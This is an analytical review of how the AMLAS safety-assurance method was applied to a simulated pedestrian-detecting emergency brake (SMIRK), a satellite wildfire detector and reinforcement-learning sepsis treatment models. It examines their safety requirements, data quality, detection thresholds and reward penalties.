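The 50 m distance appears to be a miscalculation. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h each second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds and covers 25 m. It would cover 50 m in three seconds only if it didn't slow down at all. The mistake is on the safe side, since it gives the system an extra 25 m, or 1.5 seconds at full speed, to react. SMIRK also uses 50 m for its miss rate and robustness requirements, without giving a separate reason.

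Their other simplification, also cautious, is to assume that anyone within a metre of the crossing intends to cross, so the car will sometimes stop for people who don't. They set no requirement against unnecessary stops, which would have forced them to weigh the risk of stopping unnecessarily against the risk of failing to stop for a pedestrian.

### Sepsis treatment and its four hazards

The AI Clinician team had no existing service to match and no braking distance to calculate. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), by Paul Festor and Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London, describes how the work began. Yan Jia, a safety researcher at York, noticed that the system had no fixed rules to stop it making obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians on the team then chose treatments they considered unquestionably dangerous.

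Festor and colleagues define the four hazardous scenarios partly by two pressures, mean arterial pressure and central venous pressure, both in millimetres of mercury. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. Central venous pressure is measured near the heart and roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Main danger | How often doctors made this decision for such patients |
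|---|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Arterial pressure below 55 | Organ failure and death | 54% |
| B. Maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | Arterial pressure above 95 | Organ failure, bleeding and stroke | 3% |
| C. No fluid | Arterial pressure of 55 or less, venous pressure of 5 or less | Low blood pressure and a probable lack of fluid, both untreated | 54% |
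| D. Maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | Arterial pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | Fluid overload and organ failure | 37% |

Expert clinicians refined the scenarios over several rounds, using their judgement and the medical literature. They could use only measurements in the hospital records. Venous pressure, for example, is a poor guide to fluid volume, but it was the closest measurement available.

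Paterson and colleagues report that stages 1 and 2 were a significant challenge in this project because sepsis and the hospital setting are both complex and uncertain. Clinicians, machine learning developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the model's output could contribute to them. Festor and colleagues explain more specifically that experts disagree on how to treat sepsis, and that no good simulator exists for finding the limits of safe treatment without endangering patients. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, had a simulator and could check a time threshold against braking distances.

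The cut-offs are therefore partly arbitrary. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that low and high blood pressure have no clear thresholds, so they repeated their comparison of doctors and the model across a range of them. This was sensible, because a result that held only at a threshold of 55 would mean very little.

A harder problem is that doctors made the "unsafe" decision in more than half of the cases that fit scenarios A and C. Either intensive-care doctors often leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated, or the definitions count many justified decisions as unsafe. The team's analysis of scenario A suggests that the definitions are at least partly responsible. It found that patients who received unsafe decisions tended to be less ill by other measures, so doctors may have accepted low blood pressure in people who were otherwise doing fairly well.

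There were other legitimate exceptions. Scenario B can be the right treatment for patients with brain injuries who need unusually high blood pressure. The team tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had been limited or withdrawn, but expects that some people at the end of life remained in the data. Having independent doctors review a sample of these cases would help show how many of the decisions were really mistakes.

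The published scenarios for the AI Clinician also set no permitted rate of unsafe choices. A pedestrian detector has a fixed pass threshold of 93%, but Festor and colleagues judge the AI Clinician by whether it makes unsafe choices less often than doctors did. This resembles the use of FIRMS as a standard for wildfire alerts, but the doctors are a weaker standard because some of their decisions that counted as unsafe were probably correct. A model could therefore score better than the doctors partly by not making justified exceptions.

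Festor and colleagues name hazards beyond the four scenarios that a finished system should also cover, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

### Would a set of rules be enough?

There is an objection to this whole approach. If doctors can fully define safe treatment with rules, a hospital could program those rules and would not need AI. If they can't, a model that follows the rules may still be unsafe.

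The first half of the objection fails for the AI Clinician, because its rules cover so little. The patient conditions in the four scenarios apply to at most 16% of the 984,269 data points, and the rules allow any dose in the rest. Where a rule does apply, it removes only extreme choices. If the system's 25 options consist of five levels of each drug, banning the highest vasopressor dose still leaves 20 options. Festor and Komorowski argue more generally that doctors don't necessarily know the ideal dose for a patient but do know that more fluid harms someone who already has too much.

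The objection is even weaker for a pedestrian detector. "Find 93% of pedestrians" describes a result, and nobody can turn it into a program that finds them. The sepsis rules, by contrast, use only measurements the system already has, so a few lines of ordinary code could check each recommendation and block any that broke a rule.

Part of the objection therefore still holds. Within the four scenarios, no learning is necessary, and a simple filter would be more reliable. Jia had identified the lack of fixed rules as the hazard, but the team responded by penalising unsafe choices during training. Penalties make such choices less common but do not rule them out, and the retrained model still made some.

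A filter would probably have only minor drawbacks. It would treat patients with blood pressures of 54 and 56 differently, although no doctor would see much difference between them, and it would block high doses for the few patients who need them. But the AI Clinician only gives advice, so a doctor could still prescribe whatever the filter had blocked. The team could also have used a filter together with the penalties. Festor and colleagues report no comparison between the two methods.

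The second half of the objection is harder to answer. For most data points, no safety requirement limits the dose, so a model could satisfy all four rules and still give poor advice most of the time. Festor and Komorowski compare the rules to stopping a self-driving car from reversing into a wall, which makes the car safer but not safe. In their paper with colleagues, they call the approach necessary but not sufficient. The rules support a claim that the system avoids four specific mistakes. Claims about its other recommendations would need different evidence, such as a clinical trial.

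### The NHS guidance on clinical hazards

Companies that sell medical AI have the same difficulty with requirements. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practice of two manufacturers. One makes a system that helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. The other predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, so that the company's staff can coach them. The researchers held three one-hour workshops with each company.

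Both companies understood the idea of starting from the safety of the whole system and expected that they could comply with it. In practice, both judged safety mostly from performance metrics, and neither explicitly derived its ML requirements from system safety requirements. The mammogram company said it was difficult to separate better performance from better safety, because a more accurate decision is a safer one. It added that once the system was part of hospital work, overall safety involved more than these metrics.

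The second company wanted no missed cases among extreme events such as deaths, and a score above 0.80 for how well the model ranks patients by risk. These targets don't define a usable system without a limit on false alarms based on how many patients the staff can coach. A model can avoid all misses by flagging everyone, and a good ranking score doesn't determine how high a patient's risk must be for them to get help.

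According to the University of York's summary of the project, AMLAS aligns closely with actual practice. That seems fair for the later stages, since both companies already kept separate test data and tested their models. But it overstates the match for stages 1 and 2, where Laher and colleagues found the clearest difference. Two companies are also a very small sample.

The project led to NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, last edited in February 2023. Most of its advice on the first two stages is about finding hazards. It recommends using one or more of six established methods. In one of these, SHARD, analysts consider what would happen if each flow of information in a system were incorrect, early, late, missing or present when it should not be.

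Asking such questions about the AI Clinician would identify hazards that the four scenarios leave out. A recommendation might arrive after the patient's condition had changed, or the system might use an old blood pressure reading. The dose could then be wrong for the patient's current condition even if it was right for the data the system used.

NHS Digital warns that engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the right hazards in time by themselves. It wants healthcare professionals to help describe the clinical pathway and set the scope in stage 1, and to help write the ML safety requirements in stage 2. The AI Clinician team had already worked this way. The analysis still needs to be revisited after early involvement, as the prostate cancer team found once its system was in clinical use.

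The guidance also calls for requirements that address human factors, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. The stronger this bias, the fewer dangerous recommendations a hospital can tolerate from the model. If doctors reject nine out of ten, the hospital can tolerate ten times as many as if they accepted them all. The AI Clinician's four scenarios concern only the dose, so they don't estimate how often doctors would catch a mistake. York's later experiment with 40 doctors in a simulated intensive-care unit addresses this question.

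NHS Digital distinguishes performance metrics from what it calls soft constraints, such as trust or how well a doctor can understand the model's output. Developers may have to judge these largely by qualitative criteria, and NHS Digital acknowledges that people define them differently. It suggests adding them to the stage 2 argument alongside performance and robustness, after early discussions between clinicians, engineers and safety specialists.

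NHS Digital warns that a high average score can hide failures on rare conditions. It says manufacturers should justify each performance metric in terms of patient safety and will usually need several. They should also set a requirement in stage 2 for data drift, which happens when the patients a model is used on begin to differ from those in its training data. But NHS Digital gives no acceptable rates of missed cases or false alarms. It says the right balance depends on the clinical use, so each manufacturer has to choose and defend its own thresholds.

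## Showing that the data are good enough

In stage 3 of AMLAS, a team must show that its data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. How much it can show depends largely on where the data come from. SMIRK's developers generated every image in a simulator, so they knew what each one contained. The wildfire team used images from another satellite, and the sepsis researchers had only records of what doctors had done.

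### SMIRK's data requirements

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements: seven on relevance, seven on completeness, and three each on balance and accuracy. They adapted most of them from the pedestrian crossing study and replaced the word "sufficient" with more specific terms. For example, the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m. The box that marks a pedestrian can be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian.

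A matrix links these data requirements to the 12 ML safety requirements. For example, it links the 50 cm limit on position errors to all three accuracy requirements, because a detector trained on badly drawn boxes will get pedestrians' positions wrong.

The matrix also makes gaps easy to find. It links the limit on missed pedestrians within 50 m to only one data requirement, that the images include every type of pedestrian. It doesn't link this limit to viewing angle or partial views, although both also affect whether a detector misses someone. The matrix also omits the data requirement for both positive and negative examples.

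### Generating and dividing the scenarios

The simulator's catalogue contains eight human figures: three women and three men in casual, business casual or business clothes, a child, and a male construction worker. A script ran 616 scenarios for each figure.

| Movement | What the script varied | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the left | 4 speeds, 7 angles, 10 distances from the car | 280 |
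| Crossing from the right | 4 speeds, 7 angles, 10 distances from the car | 280 |
| Along the road towards the car | 4 speeds, 7 positions across the road | 28 |
| Along the road away from the car | 4 speeds, 7 positions across the road | 28 |

With eight figures, this makes 4,928 scenarios. The team ran another 100 with five basic shapes (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder), which crossed the road from either side at ten distances. The car stood still throughout. That probably matters little in a simulator, but a camera on a real moving car would shake and its images would blur.

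The scripts cover the operating domain systematically, but they don't meet all of the team's own requirements. The data should include pedestrians who are standing still, but the slowest speed in the scripts is 1 m/s. As evidence that the data meet this requirement, Borg and colleagues point to the variety of box shapes, which suggests walking and running. The data should also include examples of what the camera would record during system failures, but the published data log describes none.

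The team then divided the figures and shapes among the three data sets:

| Data set | Human figures | Basic shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Business woman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No pedestrian figure appears in more than one set, because the simulated images vary so little that a detector could otherwise pass the test by recognising figures from its training data. Keeping the figures separate makes the test stricter, but it also leaves few of them in each set. The verification data contain 208,884 images, but nearly all show one of three figures, and the images are often only a tenth of a second apart. The relevant sample size for judging whether SMIRK recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance is therefore closer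 to three than to 200,000.

Partly hidden pedestrians are also scarce, appearing in only about 0.5% of the images in each of the two test sets. The simulated road has no objects that could block the view of a pedestrian, so the team counts a pedestrian as partly hidden when the bounding box touches the edge of the image.

### Inspection and automated checks

The main evidence that the data requirements are the right ones is a Fagan inspection, a formal method for reviewing documents. Reviewers from the project's partner organisations read the data specification separately, each with a checklist and an assigned perspective, and then met to compare findings. The lead authors corrected the problems, and the reviewers who had raised them checked the corrections.

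The team also used capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to estimate animal populations. If reviewers working separately find mostly the same problems, few others probably remain. Borg and colleagues don't report the number of problems found or the estimated number left, so it is hard to tell how much the inspection achieved.

Automated checks supplied much of the evidence that the data met the requirements. They tested whether images had the right dimensions, whether bounding boxes stayed inside the image, and whether pedestrians appeared at enough positions and distances. They also compared colours with a reference, so that a night-time image would stand out. The team reviewed the scripts to check relevance, and relied on the simulator's record of which pixels belonged to the pedestrian for accuracy. It also examined a sample of images by hand for relevance and accuracy.

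Even a label that follows the rules exactly can be misleading. One test image shows a pedestrian's arm and probably a single pixel of the body below it. The correct box has to include that pixel, so it is much larger than the visible arm. The detector drew a smaller box, which the test counted as an error, but Borg and colleagues call the label questionable.

### Comparison with Swedish accidents

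Borg and colleagues checked the balance of their data by comparing their figures with a Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency study of collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. The last column below follows from how they divided the figures and was not part of their comparison.

| Group | Swedish population | Accidents | Fatal accidents | All SMIRK figures | SMIRK development figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
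| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Men aged 20 or over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% | 67% |
| Women aged 20 or over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% | 33% |

The data were designed to resemble fatal accidents, and the share of women was then raised to reduce possible gender bias. The comparison covers all three data sets together, but the model was trained on only one of them, which has no children. Keeping the child for verification made that test more demanding. It also means that the balance across all three sets is no reason to expect the model to work well for children.

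Fatal accidents are a doubtful standard because a group's share of deaths doesn't determine how many examples a detector needs to recognise its members. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, so a detector might need more examples of them.

The catalogue limited the team to examining fairness by gender and age, and every child in it is a boy and every road worker a man. The team also used the catalogue, instead of traffic observations or accident statistics, to decide which pedestrians belong in the operating domain. This made it easy to meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian in the domain. On a real country road, the same eight figures would leave out girls, among others.

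### The problem of negative examples

SMIRK's developers had the most trouble with negative examples, which teach a detector what is not a pedestrian. In photographs of real roads, everything outside the labelled boxes serves as a negative example, including trees, signs, parked cars and shadows, but a simulated scene contains only what someone scripts. Apart from the scripted figures and shapes, little except the clouds varied in SMIRK's scenes.

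About 2% of the development images contained no pedestrian, which is within the 0–10% that the company behind YOLOv5 recommends. Most of these showed an empty road, and only 0.23% of all development images showed a cylinder. But Borg and colleagues found in experiments that the model needed the cylinder images to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes. Without them, it may have learned little more than to treat any object on the road as a pedestrian.

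The share of negative images is therefore a poor measure of their value, and their variety probably matters more. The team gives an animal and a traffic cone as examples of what might cause ghost braking, but its data contain only five smooth geometric solids. One of these, a cone, is similar to a traffic cone, but none resembles an animal such as a deer.

It isn't clear that the shapes are relevant, because SMIRK's operating domain allows no objects except a single pedestrian, while the data specification treats boxes, cones and spheres as things that could appear there. Borg and colleagues say they included the requirement for negative examples mainly to match the pedestrian crossing study and to anticipate assessors' questions. They consider it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data. One option would be to list the objects that a radar might pick up on a country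 road and require several versions of each.

### Borrowed satellite images

Hawkins and colleagues had no images from the instrument planned for their wildfire system. They name two existing Earth observation missions, Sentinel-2 and Landsat-8, as the sources of their training data. The planned instrument would resemble those on the two missions and use spectral bands that both have. However, every data set the paper describes comes from Landsat-8.

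For development, the team chose a public collection of Landsat-8 images of South America. It was large, included many kinds of land and fire, and came with a label for every pixel. Its known limits were that all the images came from 2018 and one continent. The team selected areas with plenty of temperate rainforest, including parts of Chile and Argentina, to match the intended use in Oregon. It kept three of the ten spectral bands and cut the images into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels.

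There were two internal test sets, one with 1,000 labelled tiles from the same collection and one with 1,428 unlabelled tiles of Oregon. The paper does not give the size of the development set.

These numbers make it doubtful that the data are complete. Hawkins and colleagues say that the data must include every combination of the conditions in the robustness requirement. There are 1,800 combinations, so a set of 1,000 tiles can't include one for each. The Oregon tiles probably add little variety, because they may all show one area on one day. The paper mentions several large images, but a single image of the stated size would produce all 1,428 tiles.

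Time of day is a clearer gap. The robustness requirement lists early morning, midday and late afternoon. Landsat-8 crosses the equator at about 10 a.m. local time on its daytime passes, so its daytime images of Oregon and South America come from mid or late morning. The team's evaluation of completeness discusses land, cloud, season and fire size but doesn't mention time of day.

The evidence for relevance is also partial. The data requirement specifies resolution, spectral band and image size, but the evaluation confirms only size and spectral range. Resolution is in doubt because Landsat-8's pixels may be wider than the planned instrument's.

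The wildfire team also notes in its practical guidance, the University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, that stored satellite images may have gone through processing that the raw images on board have not. If so, the model may need extra training and testing. The team recommends comparing the strengths and weaknesses of each available data set before choosing one, and accepts that a perfect data set is "elusive".

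### Labels from an algorithm

An algorithm labelled the Landsat-8 collection by applying conditions to seven spectral bands. Nobody corrected the labels by hand, and they may mark intense heat in cities as fire. Hawkins and colleagues compared labels with the visible images and found a small level of error, which they call a common and acceptable limitation of large data sets, but they don't give an error rate. Their own data requirement is that all samples with fires must have correct labels, so on a strict reading the data fail it. They could have tested the data against a stated tolerance, such as 1% of tiles.

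The same algorithm labelled both the development data and the 1,000 test tiles, which makes its errors hard to detect. If it marks a hot factory roof as fire, the model can learn to do the same, and the test will count the result as correct. The model raised no false alarms on the test tiles. According to the University of York guidance, however, some of the labels are probably wrong, and false alarms came to light later, for example in images of Tokyo.

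Those images belonged to the verification data, which people outside the development team collected from five places:

- New Zealand, for temperate rainforest
- North Dakota, for farmland
- Greater Tokyo, for urban land
- southern New England, for industrial land
- the Canadian prairies, for grassland

Testing in new places is a good way to find out whether a model works beyond its training data, but the fires chosen don't match the safety requirements. The collectors looked for fires under 30 m or over 100 m across. Those under 30 m are outside the model's scope, while fires of 30 to 90 m, which it must detect, are missing. The images also had no labels, so the team had to judge the results by eye.

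The same team prepared both the training and the verification data for the project's second model, which mapped burnt land. According to the University of York guidance, this did not fully comply with AMLAS, but a lighter approach was justified because errors in these maps pose no direct threat to life.

As evidence that the data are balanced, Hawkins and colleagues say that a review found a good mix of features and locations, and that they included extra images with fires because fire pixels are rare. They publish no counts. The balance requirement is only for a "suitable distribution", which almost any mix could satisfy.

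### Learning from what doctors did

The sepsis systems learned from hospital records. Each record contains a patient's measurements, the doses that doctors gave, what happened next and whether the patient survived. The algorithm estimates how well patients in a given condition do after each dose, then recommends the dose with the best estimate. It can therefore recommend a different dose from the one the doctors gave, even though it has never been used to treat a patient.

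Unlike the simulated delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained, the sepsis systems learn from a fixed dataset, so a team can split the data into the usual three sets.

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) selected adults from the MIMIC-III database who had a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on a standard scale of organ failure. They excluded patients with undocumented fluid intake, erroneous fluid data or possible withdrawal of treatment. This left 20,938 patients for training, 2,149 for tuning and 2,160 for testing.

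Recognised medical criteria show which patients the data represent. But MIMIC-III comes from a single hospital in Boston, and Jia and colleagues based their clinical workflow partly on British protocols. They would need other evidence to show that the data are relevant to a British hospital.

The records also contain no outcomes for treatments that nobody tried, which is a more basic limit. If no doctor gave a certain dose to patients in a certain condition, the algorithm has to extrapolate from other cases. Doctors avoid doses they believe are dangerous, so the records contain few examples of the harm those doses would do. SMIRK's developers could script more negative examples, but nobody can ethically give patients dangerous doses to collect the missing data.

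Even a large database can contain very little evidence about a particular decision. In the study by Festor and colleagues, only 661 of 984,269 data points fit scenario C, in which a patient has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid. Doctors gave no fluid in 356 of these cases. That leaves 305 cases as evidence about the effects of the 20 dose combinations that include fluid, an average of about 15 each.

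Jia and colleagues found that a learned treatment policy differed greatly from the patient records. They looked for jumps of more than 0.75 µg/kg/min between consecutive vasopressor doses, which can cause dangerous changes in blood pressure or heart rhythm. Doctors had made such a jump for 60 of the 2,160 test patients, or 3%. An existing model that Jia and colleagues had adapted and retrained recommended one for 756 patients, or 35%. The model was therefore recommending these jumps for hundreds of patients on the basis of relatively few examples.

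The 35% figure is also limited because the recorded patients had received the doctors' doses. The model therefore made each new recommendation for a patient who had not been treated according to its earlier ones. The records can't show how these patients would have reacted to the model's first dose, or whether the model would then have recommended the same jump.

Records also make it hard to separate the effect of a dose from the reason for giving it. Doctors tend to give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. The algorithm can correct for this only if the records show how sick the patients were. If a doctor acted on something that nobody wrote down, the algorithm may wrongly attribute the death to the dose. Festor and colleagues selected their data to limit the effect of missing context, but selection can't recover information that was never recorded.

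The penalties added for unsafe choices partly make up for these gaps by giving the model the doctors' judgement about certain treatments where the records have little evidence. The claim that those treatments are dangerous then depends on the experts and the medical literature, and the data can't confirm it.

### Which qualities the teams demonstrated

| Quality | SMIRK | Wildfire alerts | Sepsis treatment |
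|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Demonstrated for the simulator only | Partly demonstrated; resolution and image processing remain open | Demonstrated for the patient group, but not for other hospitals |
| Complete | Demonstrated for distance and position; not for standing pedestrians or system failures | Asserted | Impossible to demonstrate for untried treatments |
| Balanced | Demonstrated by age and gender for the whole collection, but not for the development data | Asserted | No claim made |
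| Accurate | Demonstrated | Asserted, with known errors | Largely assumed, after removing erroneous fluid data |

SMIRK's developers could demonstrate the most about their data because the simulator recorded the contents of every image. They would lose that advantage on real roads, where people would have to label the images. Borg and colleagues expect data management to be one of the two AMLAS stages that would change most for a real vehicle.

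## Training the model and choosing among candidates

In stage 4 of AMLAS, the SMIRK and wildfire teams each used an existing network design, so most of their decisions were about settings and scores. The sepsis teams also had to decide which outcomes to reward.

### SMIRK's detector and its threshold

Borg and colleagues chose YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, because it appeared to have the best balance of speed and accuracy for SMIRK in tests published by its developer, Ultralytics. The model has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, and takes up about 14 MB once trained. The team did not change the design or Ultralytics' default training method.

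They trained the network from scratch on about 80% of the development data, going through the images ten times, and used the other 20% for tuning. They kept all frames from the same video sequence on one side of the split so that nearly identical images would not appear on both sides.

The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score between 0 and 1, and SMIRK ignores anything below a threshold. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians but raises more false alarms. The team chose the threshold based on the requirement of at most 0.1% false positives per image. A threshold of 0.448 produced a rate of 0.1% on the 27,843 tuning images, or about 28 false positives, so its exact value depends on very few images. Borg and colleagues say they included a safety margin, but they aimed for a rate equal to the limit.

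The threshold did not generalize to new objects. The tuning images showed the same three people and the same cylinder as the training images, while the internal test data introduced a sphere and a cone. On those data, the threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.42%, about four times the limit, and SMIRK met the requirement only with its anomaly detector. If the team had kept one shape out of training and used it only for tuning, they might have noticed the problem earlier.

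They could also have raised the detector's confidence threshold. The detector missed only 0.28% of pedestrians within 50 m on the internal test data, far below the 7% limit, so they could have accepted more misses to reduce false alarms. But this would have helped only if the detector was less confident about cones than about people.

The anomaly detector needed its own threshold. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an anomaly. The team set the threshold so that the autoencoder would reject roughly as many tuning samples as there were real outliers. At first they gave it the whole camera image, but the background dominated the object. They then tried three ways of cropping, and stretching the contents of the object detector's bounding box to the proportions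 of an average pedestrian worked best.

### Choosing between versions of the detector

Each pass through the training data produces a slightly different model, and developers use a selection score to decide which one to keep. YOLOv5's score depends on the overlap between the predicted boxes and the true ones, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. An overlap level of 0.5 means that a detection counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5. Average precision then summarises, across all confidence thresholds, how well the model finds pedestrians without raising false alarms.

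YOLOv5's default selection score is:

score = 0.1 × (average precision at 0.5) + 0.9 × (mean average precision over ten levels from 0.5 to 0.95)

Borg and colleagues replaced it with average precision at 0.5 alone, because a simpler score is easier to interpret.

The default score depends heavily on how tightly the boxes fit. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of 0.5. For an overlap of 0.95, the shift can be only about 2.6% of the width. Suppose one candidate scores 0.99 at the 0.5 level and averages 0.70 over the ten levels, while another scores 0.97 and 0.80. The default score ranks the second candidate higher, by 0.817 to 0.729, but SMIRK's score ranks the first higher.

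SMIRK's choice is mostly the safer one for an emergency brake, because a model that drew tighter boxes but missed more people would be more dangerous. The car should brake for a person even if the box around them is loose. The time to collision comes from the radar, so it doesn't depend on the box.

Box quality still matters because SMIRK has to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, which the team tested separately. The anomaly detector also processes only what is inside the box, so a badly drawn box could make it reject a real person.

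SMIRK's score has other weaknesses. It gives a pedestrian missed at 15 m the same weight as one missed at 90 m, and it depends partly on confidence thresholds that SMIRK never uses. The final model scored 0.994 on the internal test data. If the other candidates were also that close to the maximum, the score would be little help in choosing among them. A better score might be the share of pedestrians within 50 m that the model misses when the threshold allows 0.1% false positives. That would be just as easy to interpret and closer to the safety requirements.

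### A wildfire detector for a small satellite

Hawkins and colleagues chose a U-Net for the wildfire system because other researchers had used one successfully to find fires in a large set of Landsat-8 images. A U-Net first shrinks an image to pick out its broad features, then expands it to label each pixel.

The team's first version used tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed significant areas of fire. They then switched to 48 by 48 pixels. Smaller tiles cut through more fires, so the training data included more fires clipped at the edge, like those the model would process on the satellite. The team also gradually reduced the network's layer sizes until they found the combination that worked best.

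Training reduces a measure of error called a loss function. The team got the best results by adding binary cross-entropy, which scores each pixel separately, to Dice loss, which measures how well the predicted fire overlaps the real one. The combination probably helped because fire pixels are rare. If a tile contains a fire of ten pixels, a model that finds no fire still labels 99.6% of the pixels correctly, but its Dice overlap is zero. The team also chose Adam, which adjusts its step size for each parameter, over stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm.

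The team compared candidates by calculating the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas for fire and for non-fire, then averaging the two. The chosen model scored 0.93 on the 1,000 labelled test tiles. After looking at the scores, the team set two cut-offs. A tile counted as a missed fire if the overlap for fire was below 0.3, and as a false alarm if the overlap for non-fire was below 0.99.

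The second cut-off is too lenient. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so in a tile without a fire, the model could wrongly mark 23 pixels and still have a non-fire overlap of 0.99. Those 23 pixels cover about two hectares, much more than the smallest fires the model has to detect. Under a literal reading of the rules, such a tile would count as a missed fire, because its fire overlap is zero. The test found no false alarms and eight missed fires, but some of the eight could have been false alarms.

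The satellite limits the choice of model, because power is scarce and a new frame arrives every five seconds. Each frame is split into about 1,450 tiles, which leaves 3.4 milliseconds per tile if the model processes them one at a time. The safety argument includes a claim that the development was sufficient given the platform's constraints. The paper gives no figures for the model's memory, power use or running time, so this part of the claim has little support.

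### How a model learns doses from rewards

The sepsis records don't show which doses were correct, so reinforcement learning relies on what happened to the patients afterwards. The algorithm divides each patient's stay into steps. At each step, the patient is in a state *s*, described by measurements such as blood pressure. The doctor takes an action *a*, here a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses. The algorithm then receives a reward *r*, and the patient moves to a new state *s′*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the algorithm tries to find the policy with the highest total reward.

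Most of the reward comes at the end, when the patient has survived or died, so the algorithm has to work out how much each earlier dose contributed. Q-learning does this by estimating a value, Q(*s*, *a*), for every action in every state. This is the total reward to expect after taking that action and choosing the best actions from then on. The algorithm repeatedly moves each estimate towards a target:

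target = *r* + γ × (highest value of Q(*s′*, *a′*) over all next actions *a′*)

The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.99, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 80, and there is no immediate reward. The target is then 79.2. If the current estimate is 60, the algorithm raises it part of the way toward 79.2. After many repetitions, the estimated values of earlier doses also reflect the reward for a patient's survival. The finished policy picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

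The target uses the dose with the highest estimated value as the next dose, even if the doctor gave a different one. This makes scarce data more dangerous, because if the few patients who received a certain dose happened to do well, the algorithm may overestimate that dose's value and therefore favour it.

### Limiting sudden changes in dose

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted an existing model that uses a neural network to estimate these values from 47 measurements. The model receives 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 if not. It also receives smaller rewards along the way, based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score and on lactate, a substance in the blood whose level tends to be high in patients who do badly:

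*r* = C₀ (if SOFA is above zero and has not changed) + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

The constants set the weight of each part and must be negative for the model to lose points when a patient gets worse. The tanh function limits the effect of a very large change in lactate. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) compares the two kinds of reward. A reward based only on survival is simpler and harder to get wrong, but it comes so rarely that the algorithm needs more data.

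Nothing in these rewards discouraged sudden changes in vasopressor dose, and the model recommended them often. Jia and colleagues made two changes. They added a measurement of how the dose had changed since the previous step, and they added a penalty to the loss function:

loss = average of (target − Q(*s*, *a*))² + λ₁ × max(|Q(*s*, *a*)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

The first term is the ordinary Q-learning error. To make the target more stable, one network picks the next action and an older copy of it estimates that action's value. The second term comes from the earlier model and discourages values above 20 or below −20. The third term is the new penalty. V is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, in µg/kg/min, and λ₂ sets the penalty's weight.

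The penalty applies only to the largest possible jump. The model's five vasopressor levels have typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A change from 0 to 0.786 exceeds the limit of 0.75, but a change from 0.04 to 0.786 is only 0.746, so the model can increase a dose almost twentyfold without a penalty. Jia and colleagues used the same limit to count dangerous jumps, so their count also excludes this increase.

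As written, the new term should have no effect. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, following the slope of the loss. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes which dose has the highest value, so V stays the same and the slope of the penalty is zero. Either Jia and colleagues' code differs from the formula, or the improvement came from the added measurement. They added the term and the measurement at the same time, so their results don't separate the two effects.

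The share of test patients with a dangerous jump fell from 35% to 8%, but the estimated value of the policy also fell, from 10.9 to 8.07. The doctors' own decisions scored 7.16. Jia and colleagues preferred the safer model to the original despite its lower estimated value. The values come from a model fitted to patient records, so the difference between them does not measure actual deaths.

In their 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues linked these choices to their hazard analysis. They traced sudden dose changes to possible causes such as missing measurements, a crude reward or an unsuitable loss function, and wrote a requirement for each. They also wrote a higher-level requirement that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice". They judged the model's 8% close enough to the doctors' 3%, but they had set no numerical threshold in the requirement, so almost any improvement could have passed.

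### Penalties in the AI Clinician's reward

Festor and colleagues changed the reward instead of the loss. From the original reward for 90-day survival, they subtracted 30 points each time a doctor in the records had made one of the four unsafe decisions, then retrained the model with Q-learning:

new reward = old reward − 30 (if the decision was unsafe)

Festor and colleagues found by trial and error that a figure of 30 was needed to change the model's behaviour. Its size can be judged only against the reward for survival. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which builds on the same sepsis research, uses 100 points for survival and −100 for death. Festor and colleagues probably used a similar scale, because they estimate the value of their original policy at 99.5.

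On that scale, 30 points equal 15 percentage points of survival probability. Ignoring discounting, the model would still recommend an unsafe dose if it estimated that the dose raised the patient's chance of survival by more than that. An assessor could reasonably ask why 15 percentage points is the right threshold, and showing that it changed the model's behaviour is a weak justification.

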